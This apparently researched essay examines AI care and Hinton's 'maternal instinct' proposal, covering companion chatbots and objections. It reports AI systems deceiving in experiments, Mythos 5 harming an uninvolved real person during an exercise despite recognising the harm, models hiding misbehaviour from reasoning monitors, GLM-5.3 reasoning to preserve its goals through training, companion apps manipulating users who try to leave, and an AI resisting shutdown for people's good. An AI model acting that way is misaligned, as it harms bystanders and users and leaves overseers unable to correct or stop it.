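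Overlap training did not always carry over to new situations. In a treasure hunt, it eliminated deception in the two larger models, but the smallest still deceived in nearly every case. In an escape room, the smallest model's deception rate fell only from 99% to 59%. Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simple agents in a game where one could lure another into a trap, and overlap training reduced the luring.

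Whether the models became more honest in general is less clear. In the burglary scenario, the honest answer to Bob is the room with the expensive item, which is also the answer the model would give itself. Training may therefore have taught it to name that room to anyone. The test with the object in two places shows that the models can give Bob's view when it differs from their own, but that test gave them no reason to deceive him. A stronger test would give the model a reason to lie when the honest answer differs from the one it would give itself.

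The measurements inside the network are also mixed. Overlap increased in the smallest and largest models, but for Gemma the team's first measure did not change. The team then found an increase in Gemma's attention layers, which is less surprising because the training acted on the output of one of those layers.

The method directly creates the overlap that Millidge expects an efficient brain to develop by itself. Byrnes's reply to Millidge suggests also testing whether the deception returns after the models are then trained on tasks where they do better by treating themselves and Bob differently.

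Even lasting honesty would not be the same as care, because an honest AI could still tell Bob where the valuables were, while an AI that cared about the owners of the house would not.

### Knowing that an act is harmful

A language model doesn't get hungry, but its pursuit of a task can override its concern for people. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the person was real and uninvolved.

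With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually told the team, when asked separately, that continuing would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. But it continued in every sample even with all 16. When the notes also explicitly told it to stop, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often went ahead in situations where they answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was only whether the person was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

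Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the person was simulated. In other runs, models acted without considering harm. Models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model.

Both failures, not thinking about the sufferer and seeing them as a kind of machine, are on Byrnes's list of ways human sympathy switches off. The causes may differ from those in humans, because these experiments don't show that the models found anyone's suffering unpleasant and so had a reason to look for excuses. A simpler possibility is that training on difficult tasks rewarded finishing them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, hard tasks, but they would need details of that training to find out.

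The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, but this is only partly reassuring because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct, and models that suspect this generally refrain from harm.

A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will treat people. Mythos 5 could identify the harm and still went ahead. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing game, too, knowledge alone was not enough to produce sharing. To find out whether a model cares about people in any useful sense, developers have to watch what it does when caring for them conflicts with its task.

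### People's attachment to chatbots

Chatbot users do have caregiving brains, and companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, affect them strongly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews research in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their chatbot more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing it than at losing other products, so mourning appears to be separate from disappointment.

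These bonds depend on companies' decisions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that an update can change a companion's personality and that a service can close without users' consent. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts became sadder, and some described losing the companion's personality entirely. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* notes that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion, so a substitute may not help.

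Researchers dispute whether any of this is attachment in the psychological sense. Khan and Blagrove (2026) use Mary Ainsworth's criteria in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. In her account, a bond that is lasting, specific to one figure and painful to lose is an attachment only if the figure also serves as a safe haven and a secure base. Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current human–robot relationship qualifies.

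Chatbots offer comfort and relieve loneliness for a while. In one study they did this about as well as talking to a stranger, but in another, daily texting with a randomly chosen person worked better. There is much less evidence that they serve as a secure base. Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without it, but few studies compare such effects with those of other kinds of support.

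A companion chatbot resembles an attachment figure in several ways, but nobody has yet shown that people's attachment systems treat it as one. Time spent with a chatbot would not show this, because infants, as Khan and Blagrove note, do not always choose the person who does most of the routine care. Researchers would need to give users a choice between their own companion and a comparable one, and see which they turned to under stress.

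Chatbots can also make people feel protective. In an audit of five companion apps, all of them used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with the general public, such messages kept people talking for longer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that a user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to be in need.

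*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting their chatbot. One worried about how the chatbot would manage without them. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, provoked a similar reaction. Many children were distressed when their pets died of neglect. In some versions, the pet instead grew up, found a partner and left, which Knox and colleagues suggest as a kinder way to end such a relationship.

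Knowing that a companion is artificial does not prevent these feelings. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions in which people often found the replies empathetic while knowing they came from a machine. A chatbot's plea can prompt care much as a cuckoo chick's call does, even though the chatbot has no need for care. In these apps the human is the parent and the AI is the infant, the reverse of Hinton's proposal. A company could remove the pleas without making its chatbot less useful.

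### What a designer could change

Engineers could use existing methods to give a language model a lasting state, the ability to learn after release, a sensitive period or a preference for one person. Leaving these features out is therefore a design choice, and for some of them it is the better one. Conflict between goals is a harder design problem, because whatever lets a model pursue a difficult task can also override its concern for people. Developers can still change what they reward during such tasks.

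A deeper difference is that language models lack feelings to learn from. In Byrnes's theory, compassion builds on a person's own displeasure, which the steering subsystem signals directly. Language models have no known equivalent of this signal. They learn the concept of distress from descriptions, and the "you" in Carauleanu and colleagues' prompts is a character in a story, just as Bob is. Overlap training may therefore bring two descriptions closer together without connecting either to anything that matters to the model.

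Care may not require such a connection. A designer could delete the agent's hunger from Yoshida and Man's formula and keep only its partner's, and the agent would still have a reason to share food. But someone would have to supply an accurate measure of the partner's need. Yoshida and Man could read it from their simulation, while a language model has only what people write, which is less reliable because people often say they are fine when they are not.

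The order of training also matters. A mouse has circuits that favour care before it knows much about the world, and it builds its knowledge around them. Developers could not easily copy this by rewarding care from the start, because an untrained network produces random text, which contains no caring behaviour to reward. They would first have to build in something like a newborn's reflexes and detectors, and that would require a different kind of system.

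## The case for AI maternal instincts and the objections to it

Hinton has not published a design for a caring AI. He offers an argument that people will need one, and it has four premises:

1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people and will try to survive and gain control.
2. People will not be able to keep such systems in check by dominating them.
3. A baby's influence over its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.
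4. An AI that cared about people would not choose to remove its care.

He concludes that developers should give AI something like a maternal instinct while people are still the ones designing it.

### From Las Vegas to Vienna

Hinton presented the idea on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Nobody has to program these in, because both help with almost any task. Hinton said that AI will replace people if it doesn't parent them.

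Three years earlier, Reser had drawn on mammalian bonds to propose an AI that becomes attached to its human companions. He had in mind a system that never stops learning. His *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) describes a memory whose contents change continuously, so that each mental state overlaps with the one before. An early bond would have to survive that change, and Hinton's proposal has the same difficulty.

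At a public event in Toronto on 12 November 2025, someone asked Hinton whether work on the proposal had begun. According to Balogh, he answered "Not really" and added that there might be other ways to coexist with superintelligent AI but that he could see none at present. Little had changed by late May 2026. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton told an audience in New York that nobody was putting much effort into making AI care about people. He blamed the race between companies to build the smartest system. In September, Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) quoted him as saying of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

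On 20 October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, Hinton compared a more capable AI to a parent with a dependent child. He also questioned whether a protective disposition could last in a system that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He had sounded more confident in Las Vegas, where he said that most caring AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct". In an interview at Starmus, he said that if people failed to make AI care about them, "we're toast".

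Three days later Hinton gave the Vienna Gödel Lecture. TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026) advertised a new way to frame coexistence with superintelligent AI, and Balogh confirms that Hinton again proposed the relation of a mother to her child as the model. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) reports his more practical advice that developers should train AI to care more about people's welfare than about its other goals, and work as hard on making it kind as on making it intelligent.

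Hinton does not expect kindness alone to be enough. That month he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). In Vienna he also asked for an agency that could block dangerous chatbots, much as regulators decide which drugs may be sold.

### Will AI outgrow human control?

Florian Aigner, an Austrian science writer who met Hinton in Vienna, thinks people should compare AI with humanity as a whole instead of with a single person. Aigner (2026), in *Menschenfreundliche AI braucht menschenfreundliche Menschen*, points out that Einstein's brain hardly differed from that of an ancestor 300,000 years ago. Einstein could develop relativity because he had writing, mathematics and other people's ideas. Humanity collectively understands all of physics, though no single person does.

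This standard is harder to meet, but AI systems can also pool their work. Lo and Zhao (2026) note in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that developers are not creating beings at all. He calls language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, but that doesn't follow, because Hinton's argument applies to any system that pursues goals competently. When Mythos 5 took harmful action against a real person during a cybersecurity exercise, the harm did not depend on whether the model had experiences.

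Hinton is pessimistic about humans staying dominant over AI because he expects it to become much more intelligent than they are. In *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) recalls Hinton's example of an adult who controls a three-year-old by offering sweets. A superintelligent AI could presumably control its overseers as easily.

Punishment can backfire even with less clever systems, as Lo and Zhao show with a mathematical model of competing AI systems. A simpler example with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose that a system loses 2 units by behaving well and 4 by hiding from inspectors altogether. The inspectors catch 80% of misbehaving systems but also penalise 10% of well-behaved ones by mistake. Behaving well is then the best option only if the penalty is between about 3 and 20 units. If the penalty is lower, the system loses least by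 misbehaving, and if it is higher, the risk of a mistaken penalty makes hiding better than behaving well.

Lo and Zhao cite a similar case from practice, in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

So dominance is unreliable, but it hasn't failed yet. Current AI systems need people to supply chips and electricity and to make repairs, which gives people some power over them. Hinton's premise is more plausible for future systems that no longer need this help.

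### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby can get its mother out of bed at night only because she already wants it fed and safe. Its cry works much like the thermometer in a heating system, which measures the temperature but does not set the target. When mother and baby want different things, the mother usually decides. She has the baby vaccinated and eventually weans it, even if it protests.

The comparison therefore supports the hope that a powerful AI would protect people, but it gives less reason to think that people would control the AI. A maternal AI could keep everyone healthy while making all the important decisions itself.

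The baby also had no part in creating its mother's motives, which natural selection shaped to help pass on her genes. That is why mothers in many species abandon or kill infants when conditions are bad. In Hinton's plan, people must be both the baby and the designer of the mother's motives. Nearly all their control comes from designing those motives, and once the AI is far more capable than they are, they depend on having done it correctly.

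A baby's control over its mother may not be the only case of the weaker controlling the stronger. Ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do, and patients can refuse a surgeon's advice. Hinton could fairly reply that these gaps are tiny compared with the one he expects between humans and AI, and that a minister's orders are backed by the state. A pet cat may be a better example. It gets food, warmth and medical treatment from a much more intelligent owner, and it can be very good at demanding them. However, the owner still decides whether the cat may breed and, often, when it dies.

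### Would a caring AI keep its care?

There is a good argument for Hinton's claim that a caring AI would stay caring. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. A loving mother would refuse a pill that ended her love for her child and left her carefree, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable systems would protect their goals for the same reason.

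The argument works only if the care is strong enough. Suppose an AI adds the value of its own projects to people's welfare multiplied by a coupling weight, w. If it keeps its care, it expects 20 units from its projects and 100 units of welfare for people. If it deletes its care, it expects 60 from its projects and leaves people with 10. It keeps its care when

20 + 100w > 60 + 10w

which means that w has to be greater than about 0.44. An AI with a weight of 0.3 would care about people to some extent and still conclude, by its own present values, that it should stop.

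The aim of the care also matters. Many people gladly take drugs that suppress hunger because they want to be rid of the hunger. The mother refuses her pill because she wants the child to be well, and ending her own worry would not achieve that. A designer who copied a biological drive too literally, as a discomfort the agent works to end, could produce an AI that was happy to have its care removed.

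An AI that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported in October 2026 that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is some evidence that models can sometimes act as the argument predicts. It also means that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care might resist its developers' attempts to correct it.

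Hinton's doubt about self-modifying code raises a different problem, which is that a system could lose its care for humans by accident. For example, it might damage that care while rewriting part of itself to get better at mathematics. It might not notice, because the damaged version would be doing the checking.

Balogh's veto lasted in his simulations only because the child could not alter it. He says he has no general result on whether a system would choose to keep such a mechanism. He suggests, but has not built, a design in which the AI's other abilities use the same internal representation as its care, so that erasing the care would make the AI less capable. But the other abilities might bypass this representation wherever it was mistaken.

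Care would also have to pass from each model to its successor. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, and Balogh cites experiments in which the new model picked up a trait of the old one from number sequences that did not mention the trait. This happened only when the two models shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Models might pass on care this way, but they have also passed on misalignment, and nobody could have filtered it out by reading the training data.

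### Selection among many systems

Even if no AI ever chose to stop caring, AI systems that cared less might become more common because companies and users copied them more. Lo and Zhao published a model of this kind of selection in November 2026. In their model, an *aligned* copy of an AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a *self-directed* copy spends everything on making more copies. They find that selection can still favour some alignment, because copies that share the same weights and computers can all fail at once and then need people to restore them.

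A simplified example shows how. Suppose a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1.5. In one generation out of ten, a shared failure destroys every copy that people do not restore. People restore all the aligned copies, each of which then leaves 1, and none of the others. If f is the aligned share of a family of AI systems, its long-run growth rate is

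0.9 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × log(f)

This is highest when f is 0.4, so selection favours a family in which 40% of the copies are aligned. A family with no aligned copies dies out at the first failure, and one with only aligned copies grows too slowly.

The advantage is fragile. In the same example, if about 31% of the self-directed copies also survived each failure, the best share of aligned copies would fall to zero. Self-directed copies might survive by restoring themselves or because people restored them by mistake. Lo and Zhao also point out that checking how an AI has behaved takes effort, while the benefits of alignment go to everyone. People may therefore leave the checking to others until hardly anyone does it. Alignment produced by strict controls can also gradually erode once the controls end.

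The model leaves out systems that deliberately protect their own goals, and these could slow the decline. But Hinton said only that *most* AI mothers would keep their instinct. A kind of AI that began as 1% of the population and multiplied 10% faster than the rest in each generation would become the majority after 49 generations. The caring majority would have to notice this growth and stop it well before then.

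### No hormones and no method

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose critique Boran summarises, objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, which does not guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change.

Thagard is right that language models differ from caregiving brains, since they have no hormones and no known counterpart to caregiving drives. But helpful behaviour does not seem to require chemistry, since Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed their partners without any. The hungry virgin mice that attacked pups show that biology does not guarantee good behaviour when incentives change, either. Thagard's objection does count against expecting an AI to be reliable because it sounds loving.

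A more practical complaint is that Hinton has no method. In Vienna he advised controlling what an AI learns first. He would show it no bad behaviour until it had learned enough about good behaviour to recognise the bad. In New York he made the same point by asking whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. He compares the present method, in which human feedback suppresses the worst of the many characters a model has learned, to putting a nice coat of paint on a rusty car.

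Developers could test this by training two models on the same texts, one with the examples of good behaviour first and one in random order, and comparing how they treat people under pressure. Putting the good examples first may be hard at full scale, because an AI needs an enormous amount of text to learn language, and ordinary fiction and history are full of cruelty. The tests of Mythos 5 also showed that knowing what good behaviour is may not be enough.

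Hinton also suggests that countries could share techniques for making AI benevolent without revealing how their most intelligent systems work. This assumes that kindness can be separated from intelligence, and Balogh's simulations offer some support for that. But his idea of tying care to an AI's other abilities would work against such sharing, because if care is harder to remove from a system, the method for producing it may also be harder to share without revealing how the rest of the system works.

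### Whose mother?

A mother's devotion to her own child can be bad for other children. Hinton described this side of human nature in New York, saying that competition between warring groups had made people loyal to their own side and "extremely nasty to the other tribe".

A programmer can tell an AI to weigh everyone equally, but that solves the problem only within a single system. If two hospitals each had an AI devoted to its own patients, both might compete for the city's last ventilator, and it would go to a patient of the cleverer AI. Governments and companies that pay for an AI will often want it to favour them.

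The philosopher B. Scot Rousse argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) that caring, in the sense that things matter to someone, is morally neutral. Members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as doctors in a medical charity do about theirs. An instruction to make an AI care is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whom the AI should care about and what it owes to everyone else.

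### Overprotection

Rousse writes mainly about how too much help from AI could harm people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this danger *human enfeeblement*, in which people hand over more and more work until they no longer know how to run their own civilisation. Rousse thinks they would lose something more basic, the ability to care about things themselves. He divides this ability into four skills: noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without a guarantee of success, and working with others through requests and promises.

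An AI might notice that its user has drifted apart from an old friend, draft an apology, estimate the chance that the friend will accept it, and arrange a dinner. Each step is helpful, but the AI has done everything that would have exercised the four skills. Rousse argues that skills like these fade without practice. He gives no measurements to show that this is happening, so it is unknown how fast they would fade, or in whom.

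An assistant that does whatever people ask could weaken them just as much as an AI mother could, and Rousse complains that current systems cater to people's immediate wants. A good carer might do better. Rousse draws on Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and the writer Brian Christian. In Gopnik's account, good caregivers support the other person's growing ability to act independently, without aiming at a fixed result. Christian adds that a carer often goes against what someone wants now for the sake of what is good for them.

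An AI that withholds help to prevent enfeeblement can become paternalistic. If it refuses to draft a user's apology because writing it would do her good, it substitutes its judgement for hers. One way to limit this is to ask people what they would like to want, an idea Rousse takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man learning French may want an instant translation but also want to be someone who practises. If he has told the AI this in advance, it can reasonably make him try first. If he has no such wish, it should just translate.

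Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, disagreed with him publicly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Care that aims to make people independent would partly do this. But children eventually catch up with their parents, and people would never catch up with a superintelligent AI, so they could not become independent of it in everything. The most important abilities for them to keep would be deciding what the AI is for and being able to stop it.

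### The word "maternal"

Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent. In her view, the metaphor assumes that care is feminine, that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women, and that a mother is the obvious person to hold responsible. She adds that the word "mother" distracts from the responsibility of the few privileged people, in a handful of companies, who are building AI.

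The biology supports her on the first point, since mothers, fathers and helpers probably share one parental circuit. Hinton could say "parental" instead of "maternal" without changing any of his four premises. According to EconoTimes, he compared the AI to a parent in his Tenerife talk.

Boran's point about self-sacrifice is a stronger objection. Real mothers set limits, get exhausted and have other aims, so an AI that gave endlessly and never resented it would be unlike any mother. The analogy makes such devotion sound familiar, though nobody has seen it. Her alternative is governance and accountability, which Hinton also wants, but regulators would still need to know what a safe system should be motivated to do.

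### Built-in submission and human control

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, responded to the Las Vegas talk in August 2025 by saying that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. LeCun would build an AI that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as two important guardrails, and also wanted many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

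In this design, the AI uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible plans, and fixed components score those results before it acts. Current language models do not work this way, so LeCun's plan needs a new kind of system. As Balogh's simulations illustrate, the guardrails also have to work as vetoes rather than penalties, and someone has to define "empathy" precisely enough for a program to score it. Since LeCun includes both empathy and submission, a designer also has to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

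Microsoft has made that decision in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company published the draft in September 2026 and had not yet used it in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

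Hinton wants AI mothers in place of AI assistants because, as Boran quotes him, "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". Microsoft, by contrast, wants people to be able to dismiss the AI at any moment. Hinton thinks people will lose that power once the AI is much cleverer than they are.

### When care and obedience conflict

Care and obedience usually recommend the same action, because most people ask for things that do them good. They come apart in cases like these:

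| Situation | If care comes first | If obedience comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help in hurting someone | The AI refuses | It helps, unless a rule forbids it |
| A user wants help with a dangerous solo climb | It may refuse or interfere | It helps |
| Its operators order a shutdown that it thinks is a mistake | It may resist | It stops |
| A criminal takes over the operators' accounts | It may refuse to serve them | It serves them |

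Neither ranking is right in every row. Putting obedience first is better for the climber, who is entitled to take risks, and putting care first is better when a criminal is giving the orders.

Shutdown is the hardest case, because a caring AI might resist it for people's own good. Whether it resists depends on how confident it is in its own judgment. Balogh cites *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed an AI that can either act or let a person switch it off. Suppose the AI has a plan with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected result is 6 − 8 = −2. If it lets people stop the plan, and they do so exactly when it is harmful, the expected result is +6. An uncertain AI that cares about people therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

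The AI's reason to let people decide weakens as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.7. Letting people decide is worth 9.9 if they never make mistakes, but less than 9.7 if they misjudge more than about 2% of plans. A superintelligent AI would probably think people misjudge more than that. It might be right about most plans, but people could not tell a justified refusal to defer from one caused by an error in the AI's values.

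For this reason, designers should probably not leave shutdown to the AI's judgement of what is good for people. They can require it to stop when its operators order it to, and still let it refuse orders to do harm. These two rules rarely conflict, because in both cases the AI does less.

Stopping can do harm too, as when the AI is running a ventilator or directing ambulances. Engineers handle this in other machines by adding a backup that takes over, and an AI could have a short, fixed period to hand over its work. A criminal who orders the AI to stop is a harder problem. If the AI may decide for itself who has the right to stop it, it can use that freedom to ignore its real operators. Without that freedom, it can be switched off by anyone who steals the operators' credentials, though the rule against doing harm should still keep the thief from using it as a weapon.
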